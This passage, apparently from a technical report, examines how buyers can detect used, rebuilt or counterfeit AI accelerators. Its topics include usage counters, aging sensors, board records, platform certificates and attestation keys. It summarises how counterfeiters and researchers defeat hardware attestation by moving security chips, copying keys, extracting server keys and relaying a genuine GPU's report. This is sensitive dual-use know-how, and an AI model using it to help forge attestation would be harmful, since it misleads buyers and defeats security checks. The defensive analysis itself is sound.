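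Repair is harder to accommodate. In Balla and colleagues' software, a report that a chip is defective blocks any later transfer to a new owner, and none of the seven functions they list can clear the report. The owner couldn't sell the chip through the system even after a perfect repair. A practical registry would need a way to record repairs and a rule for who may record them. If only the maker and its partners could, independent workshops would be at a disadvantage however good their work was. The maker also has a conflict of interest, because used accelerators compete with its new ones.

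Seagate's own refurbished drives are a useful model for honest resale. Seagate resets both SMART and FARM on these drives, according to heise online's *Fraud with Seagate hard disks*, so a cleared record isn't proof of fraud. The sale is honest because the drives are labeled as refurbished. Seagate's *The second-hand hard drive market* (2025) explains that the company prints "recertified" on a green-bordered label and also etches the word and the serial number into the drive, where a dealer can't simply peel them off. An accelerator maker could similarly sign a new certificate with the refurbishment date and revoke the original.

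The other drawback is the loss of privacy. Balla and colleagues' database links each owner's public ID to all the chips registered to it, so anyone who learned a cloud company's ID could count its accelerators and watch the number grow. But keeping sales records private can also harm buyers. Seagate told heise online that data protection prevented it from explaining how the used drives had got back into shops, so buyers could not trace them. A registry could publish activation and retirement dates without owners' names, which would be enough to catch a dealer selling old chips as new.

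Some owners would still avoid the registry. Notebookcheck reports that US lawmakers have proposed mandatory location tracking for high-end accelerators after sale, and someone running smuggled H100s in Shenzhen would be unlikely to report them to an American company. So the registry would probably have its largest gaps in the gray market, where buyers need it most.

### Usage records inside the accelerator

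A record in the accelerator itself doesn't depend on the owner's cooperation. NVIDIA documents several on its GPUs:

| Record | What it counts | Why a low number proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Time run | Seconds with NVIDIA's driver loaded | Someone may have altered it |
| Lifetime memory errors | Errors the GPU has detected since it was new | Many used GPUs may have very few |
| Remapped rows | Bad memory rows that the GPU has replaced with spares | Many used GPUs may have none |

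The first is the closest thing to an odometer. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) defines it as the cumulative number of seconds that the GPU has had the driver loaded. Three years of continuous running adds about 95 million seconds, whereas a new GPU should have only the seconds added by factory tests. The number doesn't measure how hard the GPU worked, because an idle GPU accumulates seconds as fast as one training a model if the server keeps the driver loaded.

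NVIDIA only recently made this total available to other software, between versions 590 and 595 of its management library, according to its *Change Log*. A buyer should first try the query on a GPU with a known history to see whether the total includes years when the GPU ran older drivers.

Error counts are weaker evidence, though harder for a casual seller to erase. An administrator can clear the lifetime error count on older GPUs with a single command, but NVIDIA's tool doesn't support this on the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, or on later ones such as the H100. Ampere and later GPUs also replace failing rows of memory with spare ones. NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* gives a maximum of 512 replacements and describes them as persistent for the life of the GPU.

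One remapped row could come from an early defect, but several on a supposedly new accelerator would be suspicious. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the accelerator is new. If 30% of GPUs had at least one remapped row after three years of use, a single GPU of that age would have a 70% chance of looking clean. In a delivery of eight such GPUs, the chance that all of them look clean would be 0.7⁸, or about 6%, assuming the errors are independent. These records are therefore more useful for checking a batch than a single accelerator. A buyer should also check the GPU's row-remapping failure flag. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* treats the flag as grounds for returning the GPU once NVIDIA's diagnostic tool has confirmed it.

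The hard drives show the risk of trusting any of these records too far, since FARM looked permanent until sellers learned to edit it. NVIDIA's time and error records are stored in the infoROM, a small storage area on the GPU's board. NVIDIA doesn't offer a command to clear the lifetime errors on newer GPUs, but a workshop that can replace an H100's memory stacks might also be able to rewrite or replace that storage. Moving the processor to another board could leave the old record behind. Even an honest repair can make the records misleading, since a list of remapped rows means little once someone has replaced the memory it refers to.

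As with the identity check, the buyer should read these records on a trusted server, not one the seller set up. NVIDIA could also add the running time to the report that the GPU signs with its attestation key. A remote buyer would then know that the number came from that GPU and that nobody had changed it in transit, although the signature couldn't reveal whether someone had changed the stored value before the GPU signed the report.

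One-way fuses would make the stored value much harder to change. According to Microwave Journal, a counterfeiter may be able to change a chip ID stored in fuses by turning more 0s into 1s, although nobody can turn a 1 back into a 0. In a usage counter, this weakness is harmless because it only lets a dealer add hours.

Suppose an accelerator blows one fuse for every 1,000 hours of operation. After 25,000 hours it has 25 blown fuses, and a dealer can blow more but can't restore any. Sixty fuses would cover almost seven years of continuous operation. To cheat, someone would have to stop the fuses from blowing while the accelerator was in service, perhaps by altering its firmware or cutting off the programming voltage. The first owner could do that but usually has no reason to, and a dealer who wants to lie about the chip's age gets it only after the fuses have blown.

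Caliptra has something similar by accident. Setting up an LDevID uses up a fuse slot, so a "new" chip with a used slot has almost certainly had an owner before. An unused slot doesn't show that a chip is new, since many owners never set up an LDevID. A proper fuse counter would have to be designed into the chip, so it can't help with the A100s and H100s already in use.

### How transistors slow down with age

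Wear leaves a trace even in a chip with no usage records. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. Keeping it on for long periods, especially when it is hot, gradually raises that threshold, an effect called bias temperature instability. Repeated switching causes further damage as energetic electrons lodge in the insulating layer. A worn transistor therefore turns on slightly later, which slows signals passing through the circuit.

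A ring oscillator turns this delay into a number that is easy to measure. It is a loop with an odd number of inverters, which are small gates that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Because the number is odd, the loop can never settle, and the signal keeps flipping as it goes around. A full cycle takes two laps. If there are *N* inverters and each has a delay *t*, the frequency is

*f* = 1 ÷ (2 × *N* × *t*).

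With five inverters that each take 20 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), a cycle takes 200 picoseconds and the frequency is 5 GHz. If wear adds 3% to each delay, the cycle takes 206 picoseconds and the frequency falls to about 4.85 GHz.

It is hard to know a ring's original frequency. The frequencies of two new chips of the same model may differ by more than 3%, so a slow ring may belong to a used chip or to a new one that was always slow. The review *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025) cautions that temperature and supply voltage also change the reading.

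One solution is to put two identical ring oscillators next to each other. The first runs whenever the chip does, and the second runs only during tests. Their frequencies are nearly the same in a new chip, and the gap between them grows with use. Heat and voltage affect both about equally, so most of the error they cause cancels out. A seller can't easily reverse the wear on the first ring, but anyone who found a way to run the second continuously could narrow the gap by wearing it out too.

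The other solution is for the maker to measure the frequency of each chip's ring when the chip is new and keep the result. Device identity could contribute most here. The maker could put the original frequency in the device certificate, under the same signature as the serial number. The buyer would then measure the ring again and compare, and the dealer couldn't substitute a figure from a slower chip. Both solutions require the maker to plan ahead. *Silicon Dating* (Williams, Lind and colleagues, 2020) notes that the vast majority of chips have no aging sensor.

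### Experiments on chips without sensors

Some methods try to measure age in ordinary chips. A tester can time a chip's normal circuits by having it repeat a known calculation with less and less time to finish, until the answer comes out wrong. A worn chip should need more time than it did when new. *Ageing Monitoring for Commercial Microcontrollers Based on Timing Windows* (2026) applies timing measurements to microcontrollers, small processors that control appliances and other equipment. The researchers exposed devices to degraded conditions and found that the method could detect the degradation, which supports its intended use of monitoring a device over its life. Judging a chip's age is harder for a buyer, who sees the chip only once and usually has no earlier measurement of it.

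Williams and colleagues designed their method for that situation. They use the startup pattern of static memory, which some PUFs turn into a key. Each cell's starting value depends on a race between its two halves, and only one half is under stress while the cell stores a value. A cell that has stored a 0 for years becomes more likely to start as a 1, and vice versa. Software tends to store more 0s than 1s, so a used chip's memory gradually shifts toward starting with more 1s.

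For a baseline, the researchers measured new microcontrollers, 18 of one type, six of a second and two of a third, turning each on 51 times at 20 °C. In the first type, memory cells started as 1 an average of 51.9% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between chips. The researchers then simulated five years of use on six chips of that type by raising the voltage and temperature. In the three chips that stored only 0s throughout, the average rose by 8.8 percentage points, almost six times the standard deviation between new chips.

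Real programs leave a weaker imprint because they store a mixture of values. Williams and colleagues ran five typical programs and tested whether their classifier could recognize the used chips:

| Simulated age | Program unknown | Program known |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 72.9% recognized | 82.8% recognized |
| 5 years | 84.1% recognized | 92.0% recognized |

Without knowing what a chip had been running, the method missed about 27% of chips with five months of use and 16% of those with five years. These are good results for a test that needs no special circuit or factory record and doesn't damage the chip. But they don't show how often the test would flag new chips as used, which would matter just as much to a buyer of mostly new chips.

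The method is also better at detecting that a chip has been used than at measuring for how long. Most of the change happens in the first three or four months, so a chip with two years of use may look much like one with five. A seller could try to reverse the imprint by storing the opposite values for a long time. Williams and colleagues tested this and found that lowering the method's accuracy by even less than eight percent would take a seller a lot of time. The time might be worth spending on an H100, but not on a microcontroller that sells for a few dollars.

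A chip whose key comes from a memory PUF already has a baseline for judging its age, because its correction note reflects how the cells started up when new. As the cells age, the chip has to correct more of them, so the number of corrections could serve as a rough measure of age. Makers try to limit changes in how the cells start up so that the key stays reliable, which would also make the measure less sensitive.

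None of these experiments used a modern accelerator. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is closer in subject and models the kind of transistor found in recent processors. But its detection method relies on simulated circuits and is meant to find hidden malicious circuits, not used chips.

These methods will probably be harder to use on accelerators. The microcontroller in the aging tests has only 512 bytes of static memory, and its programs leave many of those bytes at the same value for years. An accelerator's caches hold data that changes constantly, and a cell that spends equal time at 0 and 1 wears evenly and keeps its original startup behavior. The buyer would also need to read the caches before the GPU's firmware wrote to them, which probably requires the maker's help. Timing tests are also harder because a GPU adjusts its speed and voltage as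 it runs. NVIDIA is best placed to try these methods because it can control the firmware and presumably has factory measurements for GPUs that customers later return.

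## Genuine dies moved to other packages and boards

In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the buyer of two second-hand H100s asked whether they were counterfeit or refurbished. They were supposed to be the PCIe version, a card that plugs into an ordinary expansion slot and has the identification number 0x2331 in NVIDIA's product brief. Both cards reported 0x2330, which the buyer found listed for the SXM5 version, a module that fits a special socket inside a server. Each card also had a "warranty void if removed" sticker over one screw, which the buyer hadn't seen in pictures of other H100s.

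A reply recommended the confidential-computing check, saying a pass would show with some certainty that the chip was a real H100. But the check would still pass if someone had desoldered the chip from an SXM5 module and managed to get it working on a PCIe card.

Nobody in the thread established what the cards were. A moved chip would explain the number, but so would a genuine PCIe card with the wrong firmware, because the number is not signed. The stickers are weak evidence because any reseller can add one.

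The buyer could have narrowed this down without a key. Both versions use the same type of die, but NVIDIA switches off more of it on the card, leaving 14,592 processing units instead of the module's 16,896, according to TechPowerUp. NVIDIA's datasheet (2023) lists memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second for the card and 3.35 for the module. If a test program had found 16,896 units and memory faster than 2 terabytes per second, the chip almost certainly came from a module. If it had found 14,592 units and the slower memory, wrong firmware would be the better guess.

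The reply is right about attestation, whatever the cards were, because the key moves with the die and the certificate doesn't cover the board.

### What changes when a chip moves

Desoldering an H100 package removes the memory along with the GPU die, because both are in the same package. Gaming cards have separately packaged memory chips, so a rebuilder has to move them one by one. Moving a bare die into a different package is much harder, because thousands of microscopic joints connect it to the base of its package. Reports of rebuilt accelerators often mention moving a "die", but the word seems to refer to the whole package.

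The new board may not supply enough power. NVIDIA rates the H100 module at up to 700 watts and the card at 300 to 350. Power circuits on the board bring the supply down to roughly one volt, so the currents are enormous. If all the power went to the processor at 0.9 volts, the current would be

350 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 390 amperes for the card and 700 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 780 amperes for the module.

The heat lost in the board's conductors grows with the square of the current, so doubling the current quadruples the heat.

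The cooler may also be too small. A processor's temperature rise above the air around it is roughly its power multiplied by a constant that depends on the cooler. Suppose a card's cooler lets the processor run 45 °C hotter than the air at 350 watts. At 700 watts the difference would be 90 °C. In 35 °C air, that would put the processor at 125 °C, but it would slow down or shut off before getting that hot.

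A competent rebuilder would avoid both problems by setting the chip's configurable power limit to 350 watts. The buyer might then notice nothing wrong with the speed. The rebuilt card could even be faster than a real PCIe card, because a chip from a module has more working units and faster memory.

Reliability is probably the bigger loss. The rebuilder heats the package until the solder melts, cleans off the old solder, adds new solder and heats the package again. The die, base and board expand by different amounts, which strains the joints between them. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* lists cracked solder joints, failed power circuits and degraded memory among the likely faults of accelerators that have run hard for years. It also lists separation of the base's layers, which is rarer and can't be repaired. Moving a worn chip puts more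 stress on the same joints and layers. There don't seem to be any public failure rates for rebuilt accelerators, so it's hard to say how much a move shortens a chip's life.

### Rebuilt accelerators in China

The best-documented case is the trade in rebuilt gaming cards, which probably supplied the empty boards for the fake RTX 4090s. The trade grew quickly after the United States restricted exports of the RTX 4090 to China in October 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* relays a forum user's account of visiting one of the factories, where workers took apart the cards and moved the processors and memory to a "special reference" board. Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese factories disassemble Nvidia gaming GPUs to make AI accelerators* describes the new boards as custom designs for servers.

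A factory manager told the Financial Times that they were responsible for dismantling more than 4,000 gaming cards that December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. The figure comes from one person, and some of the dismantled cards may not have become working accelerators. Still, it suggests that the work was done on an industrial scale rather than by a few hobbyists.

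The work has since become more automated. Khan's *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090* describes a video from a Chinese company that converts the newer RTX 5090. The company tests each card, removes the processor and memory by machine, and solders them to a larger board with the power connector on the edge, where it is easier to reach in a server. It adds a blower-style cooler for long sessions and tests the card again. Khan guesses that the company has converted thousands.

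There is less evidence that anyone moves data-center chips to new boards. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* cites a report by the trade publication Digitimes that firms strip down A100s and H100s and rebuild them into cheap systems for running AI models, even as their reliability declines. "Strip down" could mean moving chips between boards, or only taking complete cards out of old servers. The Shenzhen workshops repair boards and memory, and one charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, according to BNN Bloomberg. A workshop with a good chip on a ruined board has an obvious reason to move the chip to another one, but the published accounts don't show how often that happens.

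An adapter can also connect a module to an ordinary computer. Wccftech's *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA’s Top H100 AI GPUs* describes a large adapter board, offered on a Chinese marketplace, that connects an SXM5 module to a PCIe slot. The chip stays on its original module, so the 0x2330 it reports is correct.

As with used chips, the fraud is selling a rebuilt accelerator as the maker's original. An H100's device certificate would help the seller do this.

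### Signed board records

To prevent this, the maker could sign a record that pairs each die with its board. For an H100 module, the record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the device's public key | 7F3A… |
| Board serial number | 88213 |
| Version | SXM5 module |
| Memory | 80 GB |
| Maximum power | 700 W |

The buyer would check the signature, challenge the chip as usual, and compare the other fields with the hardware. If someone had moved the chip to a PCIe card, the record would still describe a module. The rebuilder couldn't edit the record, and deleting it wouldn't help if the buyer knew that every genuine H100 has one. The forum reply implies that the H100 check includes no such comparison.

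The record works less well if the chip moves to another board of the same version. Only the board's serial number would differ from the record, and a rebuilder could print the recorded number, 88213, on the new board. If the number is stored in a small memory chip, the rebuilder could copy the chip's contents or move it along with the processor. A security chip with its own key would be harder to copy, but someone could move that too.

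The board factory is the natural choice to sign the board's certificate, since it knows which parts it soldered together. In the plan that Tom Katsioulas outlined to Semiconductor Engineering, that certificate contains placement data and refers to the certificate of every package on the board. After a legitimate board replacement, the maker or an authorized repairer would sign a new record and revoke the old one. An independent workshop couldn't do this, so even its good repairs would fail the check. The workshops in Shenzhen couldn't send the job to NVIDIA either, because NVIDIA can't legally repair restricted products in China.

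### Platform certificates

A platform certificate is a signed list of a computer's components. According to the Trusted Computing Group, which publishes the standard, an entry can include a component's maker, model and serial number and, for a network adapter, its network address. The current version of the standard, 2.1, dates from January 2026 and also lets the issuer record how it collected the information, so that the buyer's software can collect it the same way. Otherwise two programs might read the same part differently and report a swap that never happened.

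The computer maker usually signs the first certificate, which ties the list to a key in the computer, typically one in the TPM. A copied list won't work on another machine because that machine's TPM has a different key.

A reseller that later adds an accelerator can sign a delta certificate, which lists the change and links to the earlier certificate. Anyone can issue either kind of certificate, so the buyer has to decide whose signatures to accept. Trusting only the computer maker would make a reseller's honest upgrade look like an error, but a buyer who trusts every reseller would accept a delta certificate from one that installed a fake.

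The buyer's software can check an entry such as a serial number by reading the number from the hardware and comparing the two. But it can't check a statement that the computer has passed a security evaluation, so the buyer has to trust the signer, as the Trusted Computing Group overview points out.

The US standards agency NIST has tried platform certificates on real machines. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype built with several manufacturers, first for laptops and then for servers. Some of the manufacturers used test signing keys, and according to the guide, some of the tools were proofs of concept that nobody had yet commercialized.

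| Equipment | Who signs | What the buyer's software checks |
|---|---|---|
| HP laptop | HP's internal test authority | Current parts against the list |
| Dell server | Dell's factory authority | Current parts against the list, and the management controller's key |
| HPE server | HPE's demonstration authority | Current parts against the list, and the server's own identity certificates |
| Computers in Intel's supply chain program | Intel, using files from the computer maker | Current parts against the list, and the TPM's key number |
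| Seagate hard drive | Seagate | The drive's own key and firmware |

Seagate's method differs from the others because the drive has its own key. For most other parts, the software accepts whatever serial number the part reports.

Boyens and colleagues list the parts that the laptop tool in Intel's program scans, including the motherboard, processor, memory modules, batteries, power supplies, drives and keyboard. The list doesn't include accelerators. A buyer of AI servers should therefore ask which parts the certificate covers, because a clean result may mean that nobody recorded the most expensive parts.

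The prototype could also repeat the check while a laptop was in use. If a part had changed, it alerted an administrator, who could investigate or, if the change was authorized, create a delta certificate. This works well for legitimate repairs if the administrator knows about them, but an owner who routinely approves every alert would get little protection.

### Dell's component check

Dell sells a check of this kind called Secured Component Verification. After assembling a server, Dell runs a program that lists its parts. The server's management controller, a small computer called iDRAC, creates a key pair. Dell signs a certificate containing the list and the public key. The factory stores the certificate in iDRAC and tests it before shipping the server.

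On delivery, the buyer starts the server from a trusted copy of an operating system and runs Dell's verification program. The program checks the certificate's signatures and sends iDRAC a challenge. If either step fails, the program stops. Otherwise it makes a new list of parts, compares it with the signed one and reports any missing or different part as a "Mismatch".

Dell hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. NCC Group's *Secured Component Verification* (2021) concludes that the cryptography gives strong evidence of the server's identity, but notes that the comparison of parts includes no separate cryptographic challenge. At the time, only iDRAC and the TPM could prove their identity, and most component makers offered nothing comparable. A fake network card that reported the right serial number could presumably have passed. Newer parts with their own keys could prevent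 this, but only if Dell's program challenges them.

NCC Group's review covered attackers who get hold of a server in transit, but not a compromised factory or parts that were already bad when they reached Dell. For example, if a supplier sold Dell a rebuilt accelerator and Dell's staff didn't notice, Dell would sign a list that included it, and the buyer's check would report a match.

Dell's manual says the server version of the check doesn't cover resellers or part replacement. *How to Get Support for Secured Component Verification* tells customers who get an error to check whether anyone has replaced a part, and says Dell doesn't support components added after manufacture. A legitimate replacement will therefore keep showing up as a mismatch, and the owner needs repair records to explain it.

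Dell also offers a cloud version, which is valid for only 30 days after delivery or until someone changes the hardware, according to Dell's *What is Secured Component Verification on Cloud and on Device*. If a reseller receives the computer first, the 30 days apply to the reseller. The check is in effect a delivery inspection, and Dell's *How to Keep Device Trust Close to the Vest* says the US Department of Defense also sees it that way.

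### Which number goes on the list

A component list might identify an accelerator by its board's serial number, by the key in its die, or by both. The choice determines which swaps the buyer can detect:

| Change since the factory | List has the board number | List has the die's key | List has both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different accelerator in the slot | Found, unless someone copied the number | Found | Found |
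| The same board with a different die | Missed | Found | Found |
| The same die on a different board | Found, unless someone copied the number | Missed | Found, unless someone copied the number |

The board swap in the last row is difficult to detect. Listing the die's key makes the check much stronger against most swaps, but it doesn't help with a board swap because the die still has the right key. Even a list that also includes the board's number can fail if that number is easy to copy.

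### Factory records of dies and packages

Board records and component lists start with the finished package, so checking whether it contains the right die requires the assembly plant's records. SEMI E142, a standard from the chip industry association SEMI, defines a common format for those records. Dave Huntley of the data company PDF Solutions told Semiconductor Engineering that the format includes a die's position on the wafer and its placement in the package.

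Suppose a maker receives a suspicious accelerator whose package has the number P-5512. The maker reads the die's identity electronically and looks it up:

| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Wafer | Lot 402, wafer 18, column 12, row 7 |
| Package | P-3071 |
| Position in package | Center |

The die originally went into package P-3071, so someone either changed the number on the package or moved the die to another package. A changed number is far more likely because repackaging a die is hard.

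The standard describes a record, not a certificate, so a buyer has to ask the maker to verify it. In Katsioulas's plan, the assembly plant would also sign a certificate that ties the package's number to the die's key, so the buyer could check the connection without access to the factory's database.

Assembly plants have thin profit margins and have been slow to adopt even the basic record. Huntley was surprised by the delay, but reported that customers now required several plants to comply and that companies without the records were losing business. Signed certificates are a greater burden for plants. Huntley had seen estimates that one proposed system, based on a shared ledger, would cost each factory at least $100,000 just to host its copy.

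The record describes the package as it was when the plant finished it. If a workshop later replaces a memory stack, the record will be out of date unless someone adds the repair. E142 covers assembly and testing, so a maker would need a separate procedure for recording repairs.

### Packages with several dies

A large accelerator can contain several processor dies as well as memory, sometimes from different companies. Nitza Basoco of Teradyne gave Semiconductor Engineering the example of a package with ten chiplets, small dies that work together as one chip. Each chiplet has its own identity, but some sit underneath others, where nobody can read a printed mark. The package has another number on the outside, which a later layer of plastic may also cover.

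The identities inside therefore have to be electronic. If every chiplet had a key and a certificate, the main die could challenge the others whenever the accelerator started and include the results in its own signed report. The buyer would still deal with a single device. But this would only show that each chiplet was genuine. To show that these ten belonged together, the assembly plant or the company that designed the package would also have to sign a list of them.

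The list must be very accurate. If a plant recorded each chiplet correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance of getting all ten in a package right would be 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%, so about one genuine package in a hundred would look fraudulent. With one error per million chiplets, about one in 100,000 would. John Carulli of the test equipment maker Advantest calls for roughly that level of reliability.

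Chiplets from different companies also need a common way to identify themselves. Mike Borza of the chip design company Synopsys said in Semiconductor Engineering that the UCIe Consortium, which sets standards for connections between chiplets, is working on this. Its work concerns digital chips with dense connections, so it may not help with other kinds.

Memory stacks are the most likely part of an accelerator's package to lack a key. An H100 would still pass its certificate check after a workshop replaced one of its stacks. A memory test would reveal a replacement that was too small or too slow, but probably not a worn stack of the right type, because its capacity and speed would be correct, at least at first.

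A maker could still track stacks that have no keys. If each had a permanent serial number that the main die could read, the assembly plant could sign a list of the numbers, and the main die could include the numbers it currently reads in its signed report. A replacement stack's number would not match the list. Changing the number inside a finished stack would probably cost more than the fraud was worth, so a plain serial number there would be better evidence than one printed on a label.

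Where parts have no individual numbers, the plant can record only the batch. Michael Schuldenfrei of Emerson Test and Measurement lists this batch data among the records an assembly plant should provide. It would help a maker trace a bad batch of memory, but a buyer couldn't use it to tell whether someone had swapped one stack for another of the same type.

### What an inspector could see

Moving a chip requires melting solder, so it leaves more evidence than selling a used chip as new, and most of that evidence is under the cooler.

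| Change | What an inspector might notice | When an inspector would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Module chip on a PCIe card | Wrong processor marking, solder residue, an unfamiliar board | The rebuilder engraved a new marking and used a genuine card's board |
| Gaming chip on a custom board | Different layout, connector position or cooler | The inspector has no picture of the original |
| Chip on another board of the same model | Uneven solder under X-ray, residue, scorched parts | A machine did the soldering and someone cleaned the board |
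| Replaced memory stack | Disturbed filler around the stack, a slight difference in height or color | The new stack is the same type and the work is neat |
| Different die in the package | A disturbed seal, or joints that differ from a genuine part in a three-dimensional X-ray | The inspector checks only the outside |

Some of these signs take seconds to check. NVIDIA lists the H100 PCIe card as passively cooled, meaning it relies on the server's fans, so a card with a blower isn't in its original state. NVIDIA designates the card's processor GH100-200, and a different designation on the marking under the cooler would be strong evidence that the chip had been moved.

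A chip moved to another board of the same model is the hardest case to judge. Both parts are genuine and were designed for each other, so only the soldering can reveal the move, and a legitimate repair can't be told from fraud if both are done well. X-rays can show large gaps or uneven balls of solder, but some factory soldering has these flaws too. The inspector would need several genuine accelerators for comparison, or the maker's record of which chip went on which board.

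The buyer on the forum could have checked for several of these signs by removing the cooler, but that would probably have meant breaking the sticker on the screw and perhaps losing the right to return the cards.

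## Genuine keys answering for other hardware

When someone moves an H100's die to another board, the key moves with it, and the buyer still gets a processor that works more or less like an H100. The buyer is worse off when the key is in one chip and a different chip does the work. The certificate check still passes, because a genuine key signed the challenge, but the second chip could be anything.

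A counterfeiter can use a genuine key in a fake by soldering on a security chip from a genuine product, or by reading the key out of a genuine device and writing it into many fakes. The counterfeiter can also leave the key in the genuine device and build a fake that forwards every challenge to that device and returns its answer.

| Case | What the buyer sees | Genuine devices needed | What could expose it |
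|---|---|---|---|
| Moved security chip | A valid certificate that no other product has | One per fake | Solder marks, or a processor that doesn't match the certificate |
| Copied key | A valid certificate that other products also have | One for many fakes | Somebody comparing certificates |
| Borrowed answer | A valid certificate, as long as the fake can reach the genuine device | One, which has to stay switched on | Disconnecting the fake |

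### Security chips moved to other products

The best-documented examples come from phone repair. Apple paired each iPhone 13 with its screen through a small chip on the screen, and at first a replacement screen disabled Face ID, even if it came from an identical new iPhone. iFixit, which publishes repair guides, found that the most skilled repair shops got around this by moving the chip from the broken screen to the replacement. One shop had been moving screen chips since the iPhone X, partly to avoid warnings about non-genuine parts, and could do it in about 15 minutes. It was also stocking refurbished and third-party screens with an empty slot for the customer's original chip. Apple later said a software update would stop screen replacements from disabling Face ID.

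Repairers do something similar with batteries. Newer iPhones display a warning if they can't verify a replacement battery. A guide on iFixit from the repair firm REWA LAB explains how to remove the warning by moving the original battery's electronics, including the authentication module, to the replacement. The phone then recognizes the old electronics, although the cell that stores the energy is new.

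These are repairs, and the customer usually knows about the new part. The same work would be fraud if the shop charged for an original Apple screen.

Some printer makers openly allow reused chips. An HP firmware update in 2016 blocked certain cartridges with cloned security chips, but HP's *Dedicated to the best printing experience* (2016) stressed that third-party cartridges with original HP chips still worked. HP's current printers are also meant to accept "new or reused HP chips". The printer's check therefore verifies who made the chip but not what ink is in the cartridge. Canon's *Customer Advisory on Counterfeit Inkjet Cartridges* describes sellers who refilled used Canon cartridges with other ink and sold them as new. Because they reused the whole cartridge, they didn't have to move the chip. Canon's investigators found the fraud by testing the ink and examining the orange caps.

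The data center equipment most exposed to this fraud keeps its identity in a separate chip, as some NVIDIA switch trays do. If someone moved such a chip to a fake board and got the board to work with it, the signature check would pass. The obvious source for the chip would be a genuine board with a dead processor, since that board is worth little otherwise.

Revocation helps against a moved key only if the donor device's owner reported the device as scrapped, and there is no duplicate certificate to find. The better defense is to put the key inside the main die, as in the H100, so that it can't be moved without the processor.

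### Keys copied into many devices

An Android phone can use an attestation key to prove to an app that its hardware and software are secure. Makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a batch key from Google on each one (Google, 2019). Many phones deliberately shared each batch key, because apps could have used a unique key to track a phone's owner.

Some manufacturers didn't protect these keys well enough, according to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide from an attestation software developer. People copied leaked keys into other phones, for example to make a modified phone pass as an unmodified one. Google can revoke a leaked key, but every legitimate phone in the batch then also fails the check. Community reports suggest that traded keys last from a few days to a couple of weeks once many people use them. Many sellers apparently offer keys that Google has already revoked.

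Google has since moved to a separate key pair for each phone. According to *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022), the phone generates the pair itself and the factory collects only the public key. Google's servers later use that key to identify the phone and issue it certificates, which are generally valid for up to two months. Bires expected Google to require the new system from Android 13, but according to A-SIT Plus, Android 15 is the version that requires it.

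The leaks A-SIT Plus describes came from careless handling of key files, so nobody needed to break into a chip. An accelerator maker that loads keys from outside during provisioning runs the same risk.

### Server keys extracted in October 2025

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they had extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel server processors with equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They needed physical access to the server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives the time needed as about 15 minutes.

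Someone with such a key can sign a report that falsely identifies an unprotected computer as a protected Intel server. According to the essay, one forged report contained nonsense and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

Chuang and colleagues also got past NVIDIA's GPU check. A GPU's report isn't tied to the virtual machine that uses the GPU, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article on the work. The researchers could therefore present a valid report from a GPU in another computer as their own. They ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any hardware protection and still passed the check.

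The attack used a report signed by a real NVIDIA GPU and didn't extract that GPU's fused key. It exploited the weak link between the GPU and the server presenting the report. A stolen Intel key wouldn't help a fake GPU pass in the buyer's own server, because the fake would still need a signature from an NVIDIA key. The result therefore matters more to someone renting GPUs remotely than to someone who has the card.

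In its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected and repeats that it considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that AMD, whose server processors the researchers also attacked, took the same position. Chuang and colleagues say Intel can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update.

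The companies' position is reasonable for a cloud provider that guards its buildings. It's less reassuring for a buyer of used equipment, because a dishonest seller can keep the hardware in a workshop for weeks.

AMD responded differently to a later attack. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a way to forge AMD servers' attestation reports using only software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD acknowledged the vulnerability and listed firmware updates for it. A buyer can check for these updates, but no update will protect a server against the October 2025 attack.

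### Borrowed answers

Security researchers use the term "cuckoo attack" when a fake device passes off a genuine device's answer as its own. *simTPM* (2019), a paper on security chips for phones, credits Parno with identifying the problem, which is that users can tell they are communicating with a genuine TPM but not that it's the one in their own computer. A fresh challenge doesn't prevent this, because the fake forwards it to the genuine device, which signs it as usual.

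*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a proposal to split the check into two parts. Existence checking confirms that a genuine security module is answering, and residence checking confirms that the module is inside the device being checked. An ordinary certificate check confirms only existence.

According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the report to the network connection, which might have added residence, but none stopped relaying. A customer could verify a legitimate server and then send encrypted data to a malicious one. The affected systems include one that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

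*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the GPU's report inside the Intel processor's report, so that one signature covers both. The system also requires later reports to come from the same network address. This makes it harder to present a report from another computer, but the protection depends on the Intel key, which an attacker with physical access to the server may be able to extract. An attacker could probably also satisfy the address rule by routing all the traffic through one address.

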